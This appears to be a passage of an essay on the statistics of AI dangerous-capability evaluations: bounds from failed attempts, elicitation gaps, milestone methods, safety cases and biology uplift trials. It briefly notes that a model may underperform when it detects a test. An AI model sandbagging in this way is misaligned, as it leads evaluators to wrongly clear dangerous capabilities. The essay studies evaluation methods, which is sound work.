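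The 1/μ prior gives no usable answer, because it puts infinite weight near zero and observing zero events doesn't reduce that weight. Cutting the prior off at some small value would make the bound depend on the cutoff. The bound is 0.44 events with a cutoff at a thousandth of an event, and 0.18 with a cutoff at a millionth. Feldman and Cousins think it is misguided to search for a prior that expresses ignorance. They think scientists should use their own informed priors when making decisions, but they prefer confidence intervals for publishing results.

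Allowing some probability that the rate is exactly zero has an even larger effect. Suppose a new drug causes no reactions in 100 patients, and a researcher initially gave a 50% chance to a rate of exactly zero and spread the other 50% evenly over rates up to 100%. The Bayes factor in favour of zero is 101, so the probability that the drug never causes a reaction rises to 99%. The 95% Bayesian bound is therefore zero, whereas the ordinary bound is 2.95%. If the researcher had spread the other 50% evenly over rates from 0 to 1%, the Bayes factor would have been only 1.6.

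With a confident enough prior, the experiment barely changes the bound. Someone who is certain the reaction rate is below 1%, and considers every rate up to that point equally likely, starts with a 95% bound of 0.95%. After 100 patients without a reaction, the bound is 0.92%. Printing both bounds side by side would show readers how little the data contributed.

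## From failed attempts in a model evaluation to a limit on the model's capability

To find out whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, evaluators usually have it attempt the task. If every attempt fails, they have a null result. They need two inferences to turn that result into a limit on what the model can do. They first use the failures to infer the model's success rate, which is the probability that one attempt succeeds. They then use the success rate to infer its capability, which is the best it could do for the people they are worried about. The two can differ because other people may be better than the evaluators at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training and computing budget to draw out a model's best performance.

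### An actor who can keep trying

Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 2.95%. An actor who gets one attempt will then probably fail. But if the success rate is 2.95%, an actor who makes 100 attempts fails every time with probability (1 − 0.0295)¹⁰⁰, or 5%. The evaluators' result is therefore consistent with a 95% chance that this actor succeeds at least once.

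More testing doesn't help if the actor gets more attempts too. At the upper bound, n attempts all fail 5% of the time by definition, so an actor with n attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding, whether n is 20 or 20,000. For an actor with k attempts, the highest chance of success consistent with n clean attempts is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

| Actor's attempts as a share of the evaluators' | Highest chance of at least one success |
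|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 26% |
| Equal | 95% |
| Twice as many | 99.8% |

To show that an actor has no more than a 1% chance of succeeding, evaluators need about 300 attempts with no successes for every attempt the actor might make. If the actor can make 1,000 attempts, evaluators need about 300,000.

This is a worst case, since the true success rate may be far below the bound or zero. Extra attempts also help an actor less if they can't recognise a success. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in worked, but someone with a hundred different recipes for a toxin would have to test them to find out which work. On the other hand, the formula treats the attempts as independent, and a real actor can learn from each failure.

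### One task many times, or many tasks once

A hundred failures at one task put an upper bound of 2.95% on the model's success rate at that task only. One failure at each of a hundred different tasks puts the same bound on its average success rate over tasks of that kind. An average of 2.95% could mean that the model has a 2.95% chance at every task, or that it always solves 2.95% of tasks and never solves the rest. The difference matters to an actor who picks a task at random and attempts it 100 times. The actor has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case but only a 2.95% chance in the second, where repeating an attempt doesn't change the result.

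*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) generalises this problem. If evaluators make n attempts at each task, the results determine the average chance of success within k attempts for any k up to n. For larger k, the results are generally consistent with a range of values, and adding more tasks doesn't reduce that range to a single value. Singh and Singh derive a conservative limit for larger k from the share of tasks with no successes. If that share is 100%, a one-sided version of their limit is the formula above, with n replaced by the total number of attempts across all tasks. The worst case is that every task has the same small success rate.

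More attempts per task can't replace more tasks either, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show. They split the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts. With M tasks and n attempts at each, the squared standard error is

(τ² + w/n) / M

where τ² is the variance of the success rate from task to task and w is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. Extra attempts shrink only w/n. In an example adapted from theirs, a model succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. One attempt at each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Ten attempts at each reduce it to 2.9, and no number of attempts can bring it below 2.6. Spending the same thousand attempts on a thousand tasks would bring it down to 1.5.

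The formula assumes that the evaluators drew their tasks at random from the ones that matter, which they can seldom do. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so this doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks. But without some link between the test prompts and real use, a null result places no limit on harm in use, because the harm may be concentrated in requests that the test doesn't include.

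### Testing against a fixed rate

If regulators agree on a success rate p₀ that would be too high, evaluators can test whether the model's rate is below it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper on the site of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set this up as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluators assume the rate is at least p₀ and reject that assumption if the model succeeds too rarely. This is equivalent to checking that the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is below p₀.

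Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also calculate power, which here is the chance that a harmless model passes. Suppose p₀ is 1%. A test that allows no successes needs the 299 attempts calculated earlier. A harmless model with a true rate of 0.1% would fail that test about 26% of the time, because it would succeed at least once. With 473 attempts, the evaluators can allow one success at the same 5% error rate, and the harmless model fails only 8% of the time.

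They propose a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. After each attempt, the evaluators update the likelihood ratio between a harmless rate and p₀, and stop when it favours one of them strongly enough. In the example, requiring a ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of 0.1% over 1% lets a run with no successes stop after 332 attempts instead of 473. No valid test at this confidence level could stop such a run before attempt 299, because a model with a 1% success rate would still have more than a 5% chance of failing every attempt.

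Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the Bonferroni correction and the related Simes correction when assessing several capabilities at once. They also report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

A per-attempt threshold is hard to interpret without an assumption about how many attempts the actor gets. At a success rate just below 1%, an actor with 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that overall chance below 1% requires a p₀ of about 0.003%, and the test then needs roughly 90,000 attempts without a success.

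### How much a clean result should change our minds

Kaur asks how far a result without a single harmful answer should shift belief between two specific hypotheses, one with a harm rate p and one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate, after n clean prompts, is

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

As p shrinks, this ratio approaches 1, just as the tutoring trial's ratio did when the assumed benefit shrank. The same 520 prompts therefore give strong evidence about a common harm but almost none about a rare one.

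| | Rate of 1% against 0.5% | Rate of 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the lower rate from 520 clean prompts | 14 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |
| Prompts needed for 2 to 1 | 138 | 13,862 |
| Prompts needed for 10 to 1 | 458 | 46,049 |
| Prompts needed for 100 to 1 | 915 | 92,097 |
| Prompts needed so that a model with the higher rate gives a clean result less than 5% of the time | 299 | 29,956 |

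How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If a regulator starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule requires evidence that favors safety by 100 to 1. That takes 915 prompts for the common harm and more than 92,000 for the rare one. With a practical limit of 100,000 prompts, Kaur calculates that a clean result can't reach even 2 to 1 for harm rates below about 1 in 70,000, and suggests that evaluators of such harms look for other kinds of evidence.

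Kaur also claims that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure when the harm is common. This is numerically correct but easy to misread. With 520 prompts, a rate of 1% predicts about five harmful answers and a rate of 0.5% predicts between two and three, so a single harmful answer is also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than none. For the rare harm, one harmful answer favours the higher rate by almost 2 to 1, far more than a clean result favours the lower one.

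Evaluators can get stronger evidence by using expert attackers as well as by using larger prompt sets. Suppose a team of experts runs an attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the result favours the acceptable model by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. Matching this with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers if the dangerous model's harm rate were 0.1%.

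The procedure has to discriminate between dangerous and acceptable models. If the campaign would also succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, perhaps because the experts supply the dangerous knowledge themselves, its failure gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 1 in favor of the model being acceptable. If it would succeed equally often against both, its failure is no evidence either way. Kaur's rates are invented for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. The rate against acceptable models is especially hard to measure, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

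### Success rates too small to observe

When a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and each attempt takes hours, evaluators can't measure its success rate by counting successes. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed dividing a task into milestones that the model has to reach in order, starting the model from a prepared state just before each milestone, and multiplying the success rates. If the model passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, its chance of completing the whole task is 1 in 10,000, and a few dozen runs per milestone are enough for a rough estimate.

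The method also tightens the bound from a null result. For one four-milestone task, Phuong and colleagues ran each of two models ten times at each milestone, and every run failed. Had each model's 40 runs been attempts at the whole task, the 97.5% upper bound on its success rate would have been 8.8%. With milestones, the highest chance of completing the whole task that is consistent with the failures at the same confidence level comes from a success rate of 8.8% at each of the four. The bound on the whole task is therefore 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

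That figure is for one complete attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, use the same 40 failures to work out how many tries an actor could have before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If each failure sends the actor back to the beginning, the limit is 169 tries at individual milestones, or 185 with a more exact, computer-assisted calculation. If the actor keeps the milestones already passed, the limit is only 10 tries, and an actor with 40, as many as the evaluators made, could have a 47% chance of finishing.

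In many real settings, progress is kept after a failed step. A hacker who has gained access to one machine on a network usually keeps that access after failing to reach the next. An evaluation that reports only the chance of completing the task in a single attempt can therefore look far more reassuring than it should.

These calculations also assume that success from a prepared state is at least as likely as success from the states the model would reach by itself, and that no hidden factor links the attempts. Suppose one actor in ten knows a prompt that makes the model succeed at all four milestones, and the model always fails without it. Each milestone then has an average success rate of 10%, and multiplying the four rates gives 1 in 10,000, but a randomly chosen actor has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding at all four. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check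 either assumption.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks that models solved often enough to measure the real success rate directly. They made 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a full attempt as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the real rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for just one task. When they counted any attempt that reached the right final answer, the real rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

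The models found routes that the milestones did not cover. This is a serious problem for a safety claim, because an actor cares only about the final result. The tasks had also been chosen for their step-by-step structure, which should have favoured the method, so the underestimate could be worse for a more open-ended task, such as breaking into a large organisation.

Phuong and colleagues had a fallback for tasks that a model couldn't finish even with milestones. At each step, a human expert reviews several actions the model proposes and picks the first that seems useful. The estimated success rate is divided by i(i + 1) whenever the expert picks the i-th proposal. Even picking the top proposal halves the estimate, so a ten-step task in which the expert always does so gets an estimate of about 1 in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were always too low and had little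 relation to the real rates. They consider the method unreliable for safety decisions.

Evaluators can also fit a curve to the success rate over a few attempts and extend it to many. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) reports that the standard methods have statistical flaws, particularly when data are scarce, and recommends using a beta-binomial model and making extra attempts at the hardest problems. Singh and Singh tested how much such forecasts depend on the statistical model's assumptions, using a public dataset with 10,000 attempts at each of more than a hundred mathematics or programming problems. They examined how precisely they could estimate the probability of failing 1,000 times in a row from 16 attempts per problem. In four cases, the highest probability consistent with the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest.

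In three of the four cases, the beta-binomial forecast of failure was 4.5% to 29% above the reference range that Singh and Singh calculated from the full dataset. In a test for dangerous capabilities, that error would be falsely reassuring. In the fourth case, the forecast understated failure by a factor of more than 85. These problems had produced some successes to fit the curve to. If every attempt has failed, the data can't determine the curve's shape, and the forecast comes entirely from the assumptions.

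### From a success rate to a capability

All these methods estimate or bound a success rate under one elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't put an upper bound on capability. A success proves that the model can do the task, so it gives a lower bound. A failure may mean only that the evaluators used the wrong prompts or tools, and they have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best ones.

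Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in which models look for and exploit flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write data beyond the memory reserved for it. When Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. If the original 5% had come from 5 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% upper bound would have been about 10%. That bound would have been correct for the original set-up, but it would not have been a limit on what the model could do, since the single-attempt rate with better software was about seven times as high.

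Kaur reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The claim that no elicitation procedure could ever produce a harmful output gets almost no support from an evaluation that finds none, however many prompts the evaluators used, though a single reproducible harmful output would refute the claim.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a simple model to show how far a lower bound can fall below the true value. They rank dangers on a single scale and estimate how dangerous an AI is by the highest level that any test detects. If the tests are equally sensitive along the whole scale and the estimate is one unit too low on average, an AI has to be three units past a danger threshold before the tests have a 95% chance of revealing that it has crossed it. If no tests cover the range just below the AI's true level, the shortfall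 grows by the width of that range. The units are abstract and the sensitivity of real tests is mostly unknown, so the model is more useful for deciding where to add tests than for correcting a score.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators can rule out misuse by a certain group without finding the best possible elicitation, as long as they are better at elicitation than that group. This is achievable in principle against amateurs, particularly if evaluators can retrain the model or use a version without safety training, but it is much harder against governments. Evaluators also lose any advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable benchmark for an AI acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out.

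The concession seems to matter more than the main claim. No finite set of tests can establish a limit on what a model might do under every conceivable elicitation, for much the same reason that no trial can show that tutoring has exactly zero effect. But most decisions concern particular actors with particular resources, and evaluators can gather evidence about how much those resources would add to what the model can do.

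### Measuring the elicitation gap

The most direct evidence comes from varying the elicitation and measuring how the score changes. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, varied the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that a model could use on each task. AISI measured performance by time horizon, here the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

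A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those may be the most worrying. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a report based on a lower budget would have contained only failures on that attack.

If the score is still rising at the largest budget, AISI treats it as a lower bound. If it has levelled off, as it did on a set of health questions, more computing power is unlikely to reveal much that the test missed. But this is evidence only about computing power, and a score that has levelled off can still jump when someone builds better tools, as GPT-4 Turbo's did. Newer models also gain more from extra computing power than older ones, so evaluators who assume this year's model will gain only as much as last year's did will probably underestimate the gain.

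Evaluators can also estimate what better elicitation would achieve without doing all of it. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, recommends that they begin with basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures by whether a little more work would probably fix them. For example, a failure to open a file is usually easier to fix than a gap in chemistry knowledge. Suppose all 100 attempts fail, but 30 of the failures look easy to fix. Counting those 30 as successes raises the 95% upper bound from 2.95% to about 38%. The higher figure depends on the evaluators' judgement, but it is a better guide to what someone with a few weeks to work on the model might achieve.

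### Safety margins and reference models

If better elicitation could improve a model's performance, evaluators can require a margin between the measured performance and a dangerous level. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers could justify claims that their systems are safe, accepts evaluations as conservative evidence only if they demonstrate a large margin. Its example is GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For models closer to the dangerous level, it is hard to rule out that later modifications will bring them to that level.

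A success rate of zero does not show whether a model failed by a little or by a lot. METR (2024) therefore favours a continuous, evenly spaced measure of dangerous capability, so that developers can state a safety buffer in its units. Time horizon is one candidate. If 10-hour tasks were the danger level, a model with a measured horizon of 2 hours would seem to have a fivefold margin, but in AISI's tests a larger token budget alone increased the horizon sevenfold.

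Someone also has to decide what level of capability counts as dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) acknowledges that capability thresholds may be fairly abstract and that turning them into tests takes an enormous amount of work on how harm might happen. Barnett and Thiergart raise a further objection to buffers meant to cover the next model as well as the current one. These buffers rely on weaker warning signs appearing well before the dangerous capability, but both could appear at the same time.

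A positive control can show whether the elicitation works. Suppose the procedure elicits the capability in 18 of 20 runs on a reference model known to have it. The procedure's detection efficiency on that model is then at least 72%, with 95% confidence. If the model under test were just as responsive as the reference, three independent runs would all fail at most about 2% of the time.

As in the hospital example, the controls may be easier to detect than the cases that matter. Developers may create a reference model by training it to do the dangerous task. That model may do the task readily when asked, while another model with the same ability may need unusual prompts. A model may also underperform when it detects a test. A detection rate measured on a reference model that doesn't underperform would then be too high for the model under test.

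### Easier tasks as stand-ins

Some dangerous tasks are unsafe or illegal to test directly, so evaluators use proxy tasks. The Google DeepMind paper notes that nobody can test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but evaluators can test whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Failing the exam is more informative than passing it if the knowledge it covers is essential to building the weapon, because someone who passes may still be far from able to build one.

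If the dangerous task requires the proxy, a model can't complete the dangerous task more often than it completes the proxy, so an upper bound of 2.95% on the proxy also applies to the dangerous task. An easy proxy also provides a margin, because a model that can't do it would need to improve at both the proxy and the rest of the task. But if the dangerous task can be done without the proxy, the bound doesn't transfer, which is how the milestone method went wrong.

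*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, defends biology tests while accepting that a written test is a weak guide to who could make a pathogen in a laboratory. It argues that if a properly elicited model does badly and clearly lacks certain knowledge, we can be more confident that it doesn't pose the corresponding risk. The essay adds that this conclusion is only as reliable as the elicitation, and that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one.

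AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, turns this reasoning into a procedure for cybersecurity. Developers first list the ways a model could cause harm, specifying an attacker, a method and a target for each. They then focus on the easiest, such as helping someone without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If the model can't do these, it very probably can't do anything harder.

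For each of these risks, developers choose capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. They justify the choice with expert opinion or with experiments that establish a baseline. They then run the exercises and explain why their elicitation was good enough. Laying out the steps lets a critic dispute a specific step, for instance by naming an easier form of attack that the developers missed.

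Barnett and Thiergart note that models can learn from material supplied during a task, so a model that narrowly fails the proxy test for each component skill might pick up what it lacks when someone gives it the right documents. This is less plausible for a model that completely fails the easiest exercises.

AISI also limits the argument to models that are clearly below the danger level. It is less confident in the argument as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the threshold itself and about whether the exercises represent real attacks start to matter. More capable models will pass the easy proxies, and developers will then need other arguments, such as that their safeguards prevent misuse. AISI says that even those arguments will usually rely on some claim about what the model can't do.

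## Trials of whether AI help makes people more capable

A model that fails at a dangerous task on its own may still help a person succeed at it. Governments and AI developers worry in particular that a model could guide someone with little training through difficult laboratory work. The quantity to bound is then uplift, the change in people's performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants.

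### The design

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, as the school system did with tutoring. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so the researchers can attribute any difference too large to be due to chance to the AI. They have to state what the group without AI can use, because the result depends on it. A chatbot helps someone with no other source of advice more than it helps someone with a search engine, so most trials give both groups the internet and only one group AI. Participants do a harmless proxy task instead of the dangerous one, as in tests of models alone.

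*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether people add anything to what the model can do. Sometimes people using AI do worse than the AI alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with an average of 22% for experts, but the latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human.

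Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, dividing performance with AI by performance without it. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. In a small trial, an infinite ratio could easily be due to chance. With no successes among 76 people, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still 3.9%, so one lucky participant in the AI group would be enough to trigger the warning.

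They also want researchers to plan each trial around the smallest effect of concern, which in their example is a fivefold increase. They ask for at least 95% power to detect it because overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. If the result isn't significant, they recommend an equivalence test.

The first well-known trials, both from January 2024, were much smaller and tested written work. OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to creating a biological threat, with 25 people in each condition. RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, with four to six teams per condition. Vaccaro and colleagues report that performance with AI was 1.15 times performance without it in OpenAI's trial and 0.94 times in RAND's. Neither difference was significant. Readers can't calculate an upper bound from those ratios without knowing how much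 the scores varied.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest laboratory trial so far is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

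Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start, these models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. The developers had switched off the safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers. Before being assigned to a group, all participants had taken a four-hour course in using language models.

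The tasks used harmless materials to simulate reverse genetics, which is making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants got goals without instructions and had to find methods and choose materials themselves. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues chose their primary endpoint, the main outcome to be tested, in advance. It was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The table's counts for the separate tasks are calculated from the published percentages and ratios.

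| Outcome | AI group (77) | Internet group (76) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

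Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that at least four of the nine successes would be in the AI group if AI made no difference. That probability, the p-value, was 0.759.

The secondary results lean towards a benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the difference in cell culture was close to significant (p = 0.059). Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture (p = 0.025). That comparison is weaker because it drops people after random assignment, and those who stayed with AI may differ from those who stayed without it. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for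 testing several tasks.

They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group that leads early in a task tends to lead at later steps too. Using a statistical model that allows for the order of the steps, they estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

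### The primary result as a bound

AI lowered the completion rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9, and their interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. For readers interested only in how much AI could have helped, the same methods give one-sided 95% upper bounds of 5.4 points on the rise and 2.2 on the ratio.

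These methods are approximate and may be inaccurate with only nine successes. An exact method, based on the same calculation as Fisher's test, bounds the odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and when success is rare the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates. The exact 95% interval is 0.15 to 3.8, and the one-sided upper bound is 3.0. Subtracting the lowest plausible rate without AI from the highest plausible rate with it gives a cautious bound on the rise in percentage points. The Clopper-Pearson limits are 2.2% without AI and 12.8% with it, so the maximum rise is 10.6 points. To guarantee at least 95% confidence, a report should use 3.0 and 10.6, even though the approximate bounds are probably more accurate.

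When successes are this rare, a report needs to give bounds on both the ratio and the rise, because the comparison group's observed rate no longer links them reliably. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by the ratio bound of 2.62 gives 17%, a rise of more than 10 points, which is outside the published interval for the rise. A ratio of 2.62 fits the data only if the internet group did better than its true rate by chance. The best-fitting true rates with that ratio are 3.2% without AI and 8.4% with it.

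Whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio also changes what the trial ruled out. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a rise of 21.6 percentage points and a ratio of 2.1. Even the cautious bound rules out a rise that large, but the trial did not rule out that AI doubles a novice's chance of finishing.

### What the trial could have detected

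Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants to give 90% power at the completion rates they expected. A separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters expected completion rates of 12% and 27%. Completion was far rarer than either the researchers or the panel expected, and Hong and colleagues concluded that their trial was underpowered.

The table shows the power of their Fisher test if the true completion rate without AI was the observed 6.6%.

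| True completion rate with AI | Ratio to 6.6% | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 14.1% | 2.1 | 35% |
| 17.4% | 2.7 | 59% |
| 21.3% | 3.2 | 80% |
| 28.2% | 4.3 | 97% |

The detection limit at 80% power is therefore a rise to about 21%, more than three times the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues give a power of 73% for detecting a rate of 17.4%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 3. They don't name the test they used to calculate that power, and 73% is too high for the Fisher test.

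The trial was underpowered to detect the planned ratio of 2.1 (35% power) but not the planned rise of 21.6 percentage points (97% power, more than intended). When completion rates are low, a doubling is harder to detect because it adds few percentage points, but a rise of a given number of points is easier to detect because there is less random variation.

The trial had about 99% power to detect the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, and even the exact upper bound of 3.0 excludes it. They published the fivefold example before the trial's results came out, so nobody chose it to fit the data. But they didn't derive it from a model of harm, and the result offers little reassurance to someone who would worry about a doubling.

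### A factor for one task and a factor for the whole sequence

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the prior and the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval. Its upper end happens to match that of the ratio for the core sequence, but the two figures measure different things.

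If a project required success on three independent tasks, and AI multiplied the success rate on each by 1.42, it would multiply the success rate for the whole project by 1.42³, or about 2.9. An upper bound of 2.62 per task would therefore still allow AI to make the whole project about 18 times as likely to succeed.

The tasks in this trial were far from independent. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so finishing the sequence depended mostly on cloning and virus production. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. If these successes had been unrelated, fewer than two of the 76 participants would have managed both, but at least five did. Some people were better at laboratory work, and raising everyone's chances at each task helps less when the same few people are already succeeding at all of them. Help also could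 not have multiplied the success rate at cell culture by more than 1.8, because 55% of the internet group already succeeded at it.

Hong and colleagues' model accounts for these differences between people and tasks. It gives a factor of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), which is slightly smaller than the factor for a typical new task.

A real project would include steps that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. If a project had ten independent steps, multiplying the chance of success at each by 1.42 would multiply the chance of finishing by 33. Nobody has measured how strongly success at those steps is linked, so neither the factor per task nor the factor for this sequence gives a bound on a complete project.

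### Why AI helped with written tests but not with the laboratory work

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of four sets of problems.

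The participants used several of the same models as in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference can't be due to newer models. It could come from the tasks, the people or how the researchers measured success.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how healthy cells look, which is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also have been poor at getting useful help from the models. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of a cell culture. But people who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture.

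A reanalysis from SecureBio and RAND suggests a third reason, that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any hands-on work. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

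Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four had used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

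If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task, compared with 14 in the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been the most capable at lab work. Still, the reanalysis weakens the argument that novices will fail for lack of tacit knowledge, however good the models become.

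### The age of the models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect future trials could find more uplift. Their evidence comes from old transcripts and checks of newer models' advice, so it doesn't show how many more people would finish the work. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by autumn 2026.

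The trial's upper bound applies to the models participants used in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. It is hard for trials to keep up with new models, because planning and running a trial takes months and developers release models faster than that.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from cheaper tests. Researchers would fit a regression, a formula relating the uplift measured in past trials to the models' scores on standard tests, and use it to estimate a new model's uplift. They would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the estimate passed a threshold. But written tests and laboratory work gave very different results for models of the same generation, so a formula fitted to written tasks could greatly overstate laboratory uplift. There are too few laboratory trials to fit a formula to those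 instead.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some biosecurity commentators argue that novices are the wrong group to test. A trained biologist who lacks one technique may need only a little help, can tell when a model is wrong, and will probably benefit from a better model before a beginner does. On this view, trials that wait for novices to succeed would detect the danger late. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific degrees.

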